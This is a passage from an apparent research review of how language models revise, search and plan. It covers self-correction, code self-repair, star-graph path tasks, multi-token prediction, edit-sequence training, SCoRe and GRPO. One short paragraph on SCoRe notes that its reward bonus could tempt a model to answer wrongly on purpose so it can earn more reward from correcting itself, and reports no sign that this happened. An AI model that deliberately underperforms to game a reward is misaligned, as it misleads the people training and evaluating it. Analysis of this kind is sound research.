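| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

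The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so small differences mean little, but the direction is the same in every row. Stopping at the correct answer can produce a large gain without any reasoning. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a blind guess among the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

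A little algebra shows when revision helps. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answer, $f$ the probability that a revision spoils a right answer and $r$ the probability that it repairs a wrong one. After one round, accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,r$$

which is an improvement only if $r/f > a/(1-a)$. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so it had to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. An accurate model has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. If $r$ and $f$ stay constant, repeated rounds lead towards $r/(r+f)$, the same form as the recovery limit in *Faith and Fate*. A perfect verifier sets $f$ to zero, and accuracy can then only stay level or rise.

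Huang and colleagues found two further problems with earlier evaluations. Revision uses extra model calls, and they thought it should be compared with other ways of using those calls. One popular method has several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.

The other problem was weak initial prompts. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the initial prompt didn't clearly require all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising this draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

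They limit their conclusion to reasoning, where models are bad at recognising their own errors, and accept that revision can improve style or safety. Yao and colleagues had already found that on a creative writing task, repeated revision raised a passage's coherence, as scored by GPT-4 itself, from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for tree of thoughts.

Researchers continued to disagree. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position to Huang and colleagues, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests models for what it calls a "self-correction blind spot". In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) still say that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without grounding from outside the model. But they are summarising earlier experiments, and a model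 trained to correct itself may behave differently from one that is only prompted to.

### Repairing code that fails its tests

For code, tests can serve as the verifier. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studied a loop in which a model writes a program, runs it against tests, explains any failure and writes a repaired version. It compared this loop with using the same number of attempts to write new programs from scratch. Both methods could use the tests to recognise a correct program, so the comparison measured whether the explanation and repair added anything.

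Repairing programs brought a modest benefit. On 300 problems from a programming benchmark called APPS, GPT-4 did best with many different first drafts and few repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as an equal number of programs written from scratch, while two drafts with ten repairs each succeeded only 0.97 times as often.

When GPT-4 worked from its own explanations of the bugs, 33.3% of its repaired programs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when human programmers wrote the explanations. GPT-4 could often fix a bug once a person had explained it, so even with tests available, its weakness at diagnosing faults limited the results.

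These problems were short and self-contained, which favours starting again over revising. Suppose instead that a program needs 50 functions and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently. A whole draft is then right only about 8% of the time, so getting a correct one takes 13 drafts on average, or 650 functions. A typical draft has only two or three faulty functions, and if the tests identify them, the model can rewrite those and leave the rest alone. If the tests show only that the program as a whole is wrong, revising loses most of its advantage over starting again. Coding agents that run tests after each edit rely on the tests to locate the faults.

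### Why tree search transfers poorly to large software

The Game of 24 is easy to search. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates that four numbers allow nearly 13,000 distinct expressions, few enough for an ordinary program to check in a moment. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so every attempt ends after three steps. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), a software framework for this kind of reasoning, still uses the puzzle to illustrate tree of thoughts.

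In software, an engineer choosing a table layout for a billing system has to come up with the options before comparing them. A search cannot select a layout that the model never proposed. The drop from 64% to 31% when GPT-3.5 took over proposing moves shows how much weak proposals can lower the results, even in a game with a short list of possible moves.

Partial programs are also hard to rate. Arithmetic can prove that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, but there is no comparable check for a table layout whose flaws appear only weeks later. Rating errors also compound over a long search. If a good branch has a 95% chance of surviving each round of rating, it has an 86% chance of surviving three rounds but only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. Keeping several good branches reduces the risk but requires more computation.

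The other obstacle is the amount of work that search requires. A branch in the Game of 24 takes a few dozen tokens. If each step of an engineering project takes an agent an hour and the project has 40 steps, keeping five versions going takes 200 hours, plus the time spent on versions that the search discards. An agent can easily copy a folder of code, but it can't as easily undo changes to a live database or emails sent to customers.

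Yao and colleagues described their tasks as relatively simple and left coding for later work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had tried and failed to use tree search in developing its reasoning model R1.

### Searching over plans for a program

Branches take much less computation to explore if they are plans in ordinary language. In the simplest version, which involves no search, a model breaks the task into easy parts and then writes code following that plan. *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) found that this raised the success rate of a single attempt by up to 25.4% relative to writing the code directly, and by up to 11.9% relative to chain of thought.

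Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, noticed that a model asked for many solutions often returns small variations on the same wrong program. Their method, PlanSearch, asks the model for three to six observations about a problem, which need not be correct. It then asks for further observations based on each single observation and each pair. From each resulting set, the model writes a solution in words, then writes a second after being told to assume the first is wrong and criticise it. The model turns each solution into pseudocode and then into Python. One problem usually yields 300 to 400 programs.

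An experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supports the focus on plans. Wang and colleagues chose 75 problems that the model solved only some of the time, and had it write five plans for each problem and 25 programs from each plan. The programs written from a given plan tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so most of the variation in success came from the plan rather than from slips in writing the code. LeCun's formula fits this result poorly because it spreads errors evenly over the tokens. The computation claim fits better because it predicts that errors cluster at the hard decisions.

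They tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, using ones published between May and September 2024. With 200 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any of the programs passes all the tests:

| Model | One attempt | 200 direct attempts | 200 attempts, each from its own plan | 200 attempts with PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
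| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about two thirds of the gain over direct attempts came from writing a plan before each program, and the rest came from the more elaborate method of combining observations.

PlanSearch produces many programs and needs a verifier to find the good one. It often lowered the success rate of a single attempt because it spreads its attempts over more unusual ideas. A few example tests help a great deal. When Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed the examples supplied with each problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.1% with only 20 submissions.

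The method added just half a percentage point to o1-mini's score. OpenAI had trained o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, to reason before answering. The gain was small partly because 200 direct attempts already solved 90.8% of the problems, which left little room to improve. But o1-mini also solved 69.5% on its first attempt, almost as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved with 200 attempts at following its own plans. Wang and colleagues thought training was the better place to encourage varied ideas, and they proposed training models on the successful plans and programs their search had found.

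## What next-token training can fail to teach, and other training objectives

Prompting and search rely on what a model has already learned. The lookahead claim is that next-token prediction does not teach a model to prepare for what comes later. The standard reply is that, by the chain rule of probability, a perfect next-token predictor would have to account for what comes later.

But a network may be unable to compute the right probabilities. Even if some network can, training may fail to find it.

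### Texts that are easy to check and hard to write in order

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, built an example of the first problem from logical formulas, such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)". Each text is a formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. For this formula, 1101 works, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A program can check any such text by putting the values into the formula.

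A model that writes the text from left to right has to choose the first value as soon as the formula ends. It may write 1 only if some full set of values begins with 1 and makes the formula true. For any formula F, we can add a new first variable N and form "not N, or F". Setting N to 0 always makes the new formula true, while setting N to 1 works only if F has a solution. Computing the correct probability of a 1 would therefore determine whether F has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly for every formula.

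Lin and colleagues conclude that a model cannot get these probabilities right for all formulas, or even come within a fixed factor of them, if its work per token grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Within this design, the only way around the limit is to let the number of parameters grow faster than any polynomial. More data and longer training make no difference. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a statement about circuit size that most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

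The theorem concerns the hardest formulas, and people have no quick method for those either. A second result in the same paper matters more for ordinary writing: the limit disappears if the model can write hidden symbols before the visible text. For example, the model could write some hidden values, then a formula that they satisfy, then the values again. Each step is easy, and the visible part can be any valid text. A hidden draft removes difficulty that comes only from the order of writing, such as having to write a file's imports before its body. It helps much less if the prompt already fixes the formula, because the model still has to search for a solution.

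*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes another way to look ahead, in which a transformer uses possible continuations from a simpler model to help predict each word.

### Failure before generation starts

Bachmann and Nagarajan studied the second problem, that training may not find a good predictor. LeCun's formula, in which errors accumulate during generation, assumes that training has gone well and that the model is nearly always right when the text so far is correct. A program that checks the output and backs up after a mistake could then get a good answer from the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task on which training itself fails, even when the test examples are the same kind as the training examples.

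Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms run outwards from one central node. The nodes have random numbers from 0 to 99. A graph with five arms might look like this:

```text
17 → 42 →  8 → 63 → 91
17 →  5 → 77 → 30 → 12
17 → 68 → 24 → 96 → 51
17 → 33 → 80 →  2 → 59
17 → 74 → 19 → 46 → 88
```

The model's prompt lists the 20 arrows in random order, not grouped by arm (96 → 51, 17 → 33, 63 → 91 and so on), followed by the start, 17, and the goal, 91. The right answer is 17, 42, 8, 63, 91.

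Working backwards makes this easy, because only one arrow leads to each number on the path. The arrow to 91 comes from 63, the one to 63 comes from 8, and the one to 8 comes from 42, which is straight after the start. Working forwards, a model has to choose among the five arrows that leave 17, and nothing distinguishes them until it has followed each arm to its end.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid most of this difficulty during training. When the model predicts 8, its context already contains the true 42, so it can find the arrow that starts at 42 and copy the other end. It can get 63 and 91 in the same way. None of these predictions requires the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

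A model that uses the shortcut can remove more than 90% of the loss and still pick the right arm only one time in five. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 100 numbers has a loss of about 4.6 per node, or 18.4 for the four nodes after the start. Copying brings the loss on the last three nodes to zero. Looking up the arrows out of 17 narrows the first choice to five nodes, and guessing evenly among them leaves a loss of 1.6.

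### Why the first choice stays hard

Further training may not remove the remaining 1.6. The argument is that the shortcut uses up the examples from which the model would have learned the solution. Getting from 91 back to 42 takes three successive lookups. The model could have learned the first lookup from predicting 63, and the first two together from predicting 8. Once it copies 8 and 63 from the nodes before them, it can learn the whole chain only from predicting 42.

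Training on that single target doesn't reward partial progress. A model that gets two of the three lookups right and one wrong still ends up at an arbitrary node. If the network had ten candidate operations for each lookup, training would have to find one combination in 1,000, or one in 10²⁰ with 20 lookups. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the problem similarly, in that only the first node after the start supports learning to reconstruct the arm.

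*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) states an informal theorem that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning full parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Parity is hard to learn through small adjustments because a rule that ignores even one digit does no better than chance on random strings.

These arguments depend on assumptions about how the network learns. A model may have met similar problems in earlier training, or it may reuse one lookup for every step, which leaves far fewer combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan list both exceptions and add that short paths can keep the search manageable.

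### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two models that they trained from scratch, a small transformer called GPT-Mini and a recurrent network called Mamba, and one that was already pretrained, OpenAI's older GPT-2 Large. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, then tested whether it could solve new graphs of that shape.

On graphs with five arms, each five nodes long including the start, GPT-Mini got 19.1% of the paths right, GPT-2 Large 19.4% and Mamba 20.2%. A model that picks an arm at random and follows it would get 20%. All three had reached perfect accuracy on their training graphs, and training the models that need less compute for up to 500 passes over the data did not help.

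Several checks support the explanation. When the experimenters supplied the first node of a randomly chosen arm, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini stayed accurate even on paths of length 40, so accumulating errors were not the cause of the failure. Training GPT-2 Large to output only the first node didn't help (it got 18.9%), so predicting the rest of the path was not what prevented it from learning the first step.

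Two changes to the training did help. One was to reverse the answer, so that the model writes 91, 63, 8, 42, 17 and each node takes one lookup. The other was to hide the true path during training. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large got right:

| Graph | Standard training | True path hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
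| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Training on reversed answers still uses next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the failure comes from combining that objective with answers written in an unhelpful order. A model that writes one token at a time can solve the task if its training text puts the easy steps first.

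The paper argues that no program wrapped around the model can recover a plan that training never taught. This is too strong for a single choice among five arms, because a loop that samples a path, checks whether it ends at the goal and tries again would need about five attempts on average. The argument is stronger when the model must make many choices. With ten in a row and a check only at the end, the loop would need nearly ten million attempts.

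### Later results on the same graphs

Researchers soon found ways to make standard training work. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) showed that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in alternative settings, and that part of the difficulty came from how the original experiments represented the problem. One of his methods shows the model the same graph several times with different goals. Because the answer changes while the arrows stay the same, the goal is presumably harder to ignore. He also proved that a solution exists in principle and found settings in which an encoder-only model, where each position can draw on text to both its left and right, solves the task consistently.

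Model size and earlier training matter too. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after ordinary next-token training, Meta's Llama 3.2 got 20% on the five-arm graph with 1 billion parameters and 100% with 3 billion. The larger model still did no better than guessing on two other graphs, scoring 5% on 20 arms and 50% on two arms of ten nodes.

A moderately larger model solved the five-arm version with the same training objective, so the original result is not a fixed barrier for next-token training, even on its own task. The larger model still failed once the graph had more or longer arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan had acknowledged that they did not test very large models.

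### Training without the true prefix

The method in the third column of the table is called teacherless training. During training, a row of identical dummy tokens takes the place of the true path in the model's input. The targets stay the same:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, \$,\dots,\$)\right]$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r_i$ is the $i$-th node of the answer and each $\$$ is a dummy token. The model has to work out 8 without having been given 42, so it can no longer copy. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first and the earlier ones afterwards, as one would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal. To name 42 correctly, it must already have worked out the rest of the path internally.

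Models are hard to train with this method. GPT-Mini and Mamba scored zero on the five-arm graph, and even GPT-2 Large scored zero with 20 arms or with paths of 20 nodes. In most of these failures, the models could not fit even the training data. In a separate experiment on adding three-digit numbers, GPT-Mini needed fewer training examples with dummy tokens than with standard training. It needed the fewest when it wrote the answer's digits in reverse.

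Unlike the graphs, which each have one right answer, a prompt for ordinary text usually has many, and a model may combine parts of different ones. Suppose half the suitable programs begin with `read file` and half with `open path`. A model that predicts the two words independently may produce `read path`. Writing one token at a time avoids this because the second word can depend on the first.

### Predicting several tokens at once

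Multi-token prediction changes the training but keeps ordinary generation. In the version by Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, most of the network is a shared trunk. On top of it sit $n$ separate output heads, and each predicts a different one of the next $n$ tokens. The loss adds up their errors:

$$L_n=-\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t})$$

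With $n=1$ this is the usual loss. The model can generate text with the first head alone, so each new token still depends on the one before it. The other heads can also propose tokens for the first head to check, which made code generation about three times as fast with four heads.

On the five-arm graph, four heads at the start node would have to predict 42, 8, 63 and 91 together. Their input does not contain 42 or 8, so copying forwards is no longer enough. The target 63 is again only one lookup from the goal. A longer path weakens the remedy. If each arm has 20 nodes, the fourth head predicts a node still 15 backward lookups from the goal.

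Gloeckle and colleagues have a more general explanation for why the method might help. Suppose that one token in a text is a decision and the tokens after it follow from that decision. Before the decision, all of these tokens are hard to predict. With three heads, the decision affects six terms of the loss: from positions before it, three predict the decision itself, two predict the next token, and one predicts the token after that. An inconsequential token affects three. With $n$ heads, a decision has weight $n(n+1)/2$ and an inconsequential token has weight $n$, so adding heads puts more emphasis on decisions.

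They trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code and compared each with a next-token model of the same size. The smallest models did worse with the new objective. At 13 billion parameters, multi-token prediction solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. These percentages are relative gains. The scores of the models with 7 billion parameters show their scale, as the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The APPS column covers that benchmark's introductory problems:

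| Training text | Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 billion tokens | 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4 | 43.1 | 31.6 | 4.3 |

Both gains shrank with more training, and the one on HumanEval disappeared. On APPS, the hardest of the three sets, the four-token model did worse than the next-token model in both runs, although in the shorter run it solved more problems when each model had 100 attempts. Similarly, on a test of grade-school mathematics, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens of training text but behind after 500 billion.

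A smaller experiment by Gloeckle and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete an invented name that had appeared earlier. Training to predict two tokens at a time helped a lot in models with up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage was gone at 100 million, where next-token training was enough to teach the skill. Predicting extra tokens can evidently speed up learning without teaching the model anything it would not have learned later.

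Training models to predict several units of text at once made a larger difference when each unit was smaller. Models that read individual bytes, roughly one character each, solved 19.3% of MBPP programming problems when trained to predict the next byte and 32.3% when trained to predict the next eight. Much of the next-byte loss comes from spelling words already begun. Predicting eight bytes brings the next word into the loss, but eight bytes is still much less than a line of code.

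DeepSeek used multi-token prediction to train its V3 model, which Thankaraj and colleagues cite as part of the evidence that the method works at scale. Research continues on versions that need less compute, such as *LightMTP* (2026). The effect on planning may be small, however. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of models trained with each objective and found only a modest difference in how far ahead they planned.

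### Putting later text earlier

Thankaraj and colleagues left the network and the objective almost unchanged and rearranged the training data instead. Their method, Trelawney, copies a piece of text from later in a document, inserts it at an earlier point and encloses it in special markers. In the five-arm example, a training answer might become:

```text
17, [preview: 8, 63], 42, 8, 63, 91
```

The preview never includes the goal or 42, since 42 would give away the decision. A preview that starts with 63 teaches the model one backward lookup, and one that starts with 8 teaches it two. Half of the training examples contain previews. The loss skips the opening marker because its position is arbitrary and the model would gain nothing from predicting it.

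With this data, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 20% to 100% on the five-arm graph and from 5% to 100% on the 20-arm graph, even when it wrote the path directly, with no preview. On the graph with two arms of ten nodes, its accuracy stayed at 50% when it wrote the path directly but reached 91% when it wrote its own preview first. The 3-billion-parameter model solved all of these graphs directly.

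Previews of varying length and position did better on the long path than previews that always covered the same nodes, which reached only 57%. Thankaraj and colleagues think the variety helps the model learn better representations. Varied previews may also help because some start near the goal and so need only a short chain of lookups.

Previews also improved accuracy on a task with many decisions. The model had to carry out a standard algorithm that sorts the nodes of a network into groups whose members can all reach one another. On the largest networks tested, accuracy rose from 27% to 48%, and to 51% when the model wrote a preview first.

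The evidence from ordinary prose is mixed. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models on simple children's stories and found that preview training made stories easier to steer toward a sentence the user specified, but did not improve stories written without one. With a specified sentence, GPT-4 preferred the preview-trained model's stories to those of a conventionally trained model given example prompts about 77% of the time. Without one, it preferred the preview-trained model's stories 40% of the time.

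Trelawney doesn't need records of how people work, because it can copy later text from any finished document. For the Python file that adds up orders, the preview might be the line that uses `Decimal`, copied from the body to above the imports. But a preview from finished code still leaves out the version with floats, the failed test and the reason for the change, so the method addresses the lookahead claim much more directly than the data claim.

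### Refining all positions together

Diffusion language models depart further from writing left to right. Wyatt and colleagues describe them as refining every position in the output window at once, over several rounds. Their examples include Google's Gemini Diffusion and LLaDA, an open model.

In one common form, the model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens in a text from those that remain. To write something new, it starts with every position hidden and fills in some in each round. Filling in only a few at a time reduces the risk of mismatched words such as `read path`, because later choices can depend on earlier ones.

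This suits the star graph. Random hiding would produce training examples with 42 and 8 missing but 63 visible, so the model would have to work backwards from 63. When generating, it could fill in 63 first, then 8, then 42. Nobody would need to reverse the answers or choose previews, because the order of the steps is no longer fixed in advance.

A diffusion model could write the body of a function before it fills in the imports. Some designs can also correct tokens they have already filled in, but the simplest cannot. Changing a table layout in a large project affects files that do not fit in one output window, so the model would still need a scaffold to open and edit them. It would also need to run the code to discover that some order files use semicolons.

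### From toy graphs to software

On the star graph task, a model can reach perfect accuracy on its training data, fail on new examples of the same kind, and succeed when the same information comes in a different order. This result does not measure how often real text causes the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example". The design is unusually harsh because the node numbers are random, so the model has no clue to the right arm until it has completed the whole chain of lookups.

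Code offers a model more clues. The prompt already hints at `Decimal`, and the training text includes discussions of why floats are unsuitable for money. A weaker form of the shortcut still exists, because once the import is in the context, a model can predict that `Decimal` will appear in the body without working out why the sum has to be exact. Some of the training signal for choosing `Decimal` is then concentrated in the import line, but thousands of other files and explanations also teach that choice.

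A large design decision may be more like the graph task. In a finished billing system, hundreds of functions fit the table layout, and a model can predict each function from the layout without considering why someone chose it. The reason may have been the need to support refunds, which appear only in much later code. The graph experiments do not test this analogy. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about novels, in which an early conflict depends on a backstory revealed later, but they admit that it is hard to test and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

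A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem by working backwards from 91 to 42 before it answers. But it has to learn to do this, and finished text seldom includes such working. On this point, the lookahead claim partly reduces to Newman's claim about data.

None of the coding results above measures performance on long projects. The problems in HumanEval and MBPP involve writing short functions, and the gains on them came from models that solved fewer than half of the problems in one attempt. To show that another objective helps with long engineering tasks, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the objective, give them the same scaffold and compare them on projects that would take a skilled person days to finish. They would also have to give both models the same reinforcement learning, because rewards for complete attempts could teach a next-token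 model much of what its pretraining did not.

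## Training models on attempts, edits and corrections, 2023 to 2026

If models struggle with long projects because they learn mostly from finished work, training them on work in progress should help. Newman had named two possible sources, recordings of people at work and the model's own attempts, and researchers tried both. They also tried an easily produced imitation of the recordings, in which a program breaks finished code into a series of edits.

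### Logs of developers at work

Google's programming tools have logged every operation on the company's code for decades. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes DIDACT, a model that Google trained on those logs.

Google trained one model on many tasks, including repairing broken builds, predicting review comments and responding to them. Each training example pairs a code file and a reason for changing it, such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment, with what the developer did next. Google designed a compact language to represent these actions, in which one instruction can rename a variable in dozens of places.

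The logs also preserve the order of events. Suppose the body of a function uses a parameter that is missing from its signature. The developer may be halfway through removing that parameter, or may have deleted it by mistake. The file looks the same in both cases, but the recent edits help show whether the model should delete the remaining uses or restore the parameter.

In one demonstration, the model started from an empty file and predicted one edit after another. It wrote a working skeleton with imports and a basic main function, then added code to read a file and write results. Later it added a filter, which required new options elsewhere in the file. This was the same kind of change the developer made when she went back to her function's signature to add `delimiter`.

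Google built three internal tools on DIDACT. Maniatis and Tarlow report enthusiastic feedback from thousands of developers, but no measured gains and no comparison with a model trained on Google's finished code, so it is unclear how much training on records of work helped. Few other organisations have such records.

### Edits made from finished programs

Public code repositories do store successive versions of programs, but only the versions that programmers chose to save. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, avoided the need for recordings by generating edits from finished code. Their algorithm, LintSeq, uses a linter, a tool that checks a program for errors without running it. It works backwards:

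1. Delete a random line from the finished program.
2. Run the linter and delete any lines that the first deletion broke, repeating until it finds no new errors.
3. Save the result as an earlier version of the program.
4. Repeat from step 1 until nothing is left.
5. Reverse the order of the versions and record what each one adds to the one before.

In the function that adds up orders, two lines depend on the `Decimal` import. If LintSeq deletes that import first, it must delete those lines too. That empties the loop and leaves `return totals` with nothing to return, so LintSeq removes the rest of the function step by step, until only the other two imports remain. From this training example, the model would learn to add the `Decimal` import and the whole function in one edit.

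Piterbarg and colleagues ran LintSeq five times on each of more than 88,900 programs, each paired with an instruction. They then fine-tuned pairs of models, one on the original programs and the other on the edits. Their smallest models had 150 million and 400 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model and test | One attempt, full programs | One attempt, edits | Ten attempts, full programs | Ten attempts, edits |
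|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, HumanEval | 9.1 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| 150M, MBPP | 11.5 | 13.6 | 21.6 | 24.4 |
| 400M, HumanEval | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| 400M, MBPP | 15.5 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 29.9 |

The single-attempt gains are uncertain. The smaller model gained 3.7 points on HumanEval, but the two scores being compared have standard errors of 2.3 and 2.6 points. Most of the gains over ten attempts are much larger than their errors, which suggests that edit training mainly made the programs more varied. Piterbarg and colleagues report that edit-trained models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters matched or beat ordinarily trained ones on a single attempt, and improved faster as the number of attempts grew.

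LintSeq's edits only insert lines. Like Trelawney's previews, they leave out abandoned attempts, such as the version with floats. They teach the model a sensible order in which to write code, but include no examples of a programmer replacing earlier code.

### Teaching a model to revise its own answer

DIDACT learned to fix developers' mistakes, and LintSeq's data contains no corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to fix its own mistakes without outside help, which prompting alone had mostly failed to achieve. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% at the first attempt but only 41.4% after a prompt to correct any errors.

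Researchers first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of corrections. When they trained it only on its own successful corrections, revision still lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 41.2%. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented this drop, but revision then raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. When they trained it on wrong answers paired with separate right answers to the same problem, revision raised accuracy by 1.8 points.

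Fine-tuning the model on corrections had two problems. The wrong answers in the training set came from the model as it was before training, so during fine-tuning it got better at correcting those mistakes and worse at correcting the new ones it was making. It also learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts solves the first problem, but when Kumar and colleagues tried the ordinary version, the model still learned to give its best answer immediately and then repeat it.

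Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training rewards only the second answer and penalises any drift in the first answer away from what the original model would have written. The model can then earn more reward only by revising well. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3 for the second answer, keeping a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

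This bonus could have an unwanted effect. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model could profit from getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The results on MATH show no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy rose. The table gives percentages of all problems. The HumanEval rows are for a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Kumar and colleagues trained on MBPP:

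| Test | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before SCoRe | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, before SCoRe | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Training changed the effect of revision on MATH from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, almost entirely because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong programs, although the model never saw the tests.

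After SCoRe training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers on MATH and changed about 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, repeated revision would take accuracy towards 86%. The rates would probably change, because the model would fix the easiest mistakes first and Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision. They also found that revision was a good use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while 16 answers with one revision each raised it by 10.5 points.

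### Reinforcing the better attempts in a group

A model trained with SCoRe checks its answer only when instructed to. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models correct themselves within a single response, before they give an answer. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for this but did not publish its algorithm. DeepSeek published the algorithm for its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

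DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, without first showing it any worked examples. A short prompt instructed the model to reason before answering, and it wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, or ran test cases on code, and rewarded correct attempts. The model also earned a separate reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

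The algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares the attempts with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take a group of eight attempts of which two pass, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failing ones less likely, through the objective

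$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to change the model too much on one batch of attempts. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which Guo and colleagues replaced every 400 steps.

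If only one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model has no difference to learn from. This seriously limits learning on hard problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a success in only about 1.6% of groups of 16.

### Rechecking and backtracking in R1

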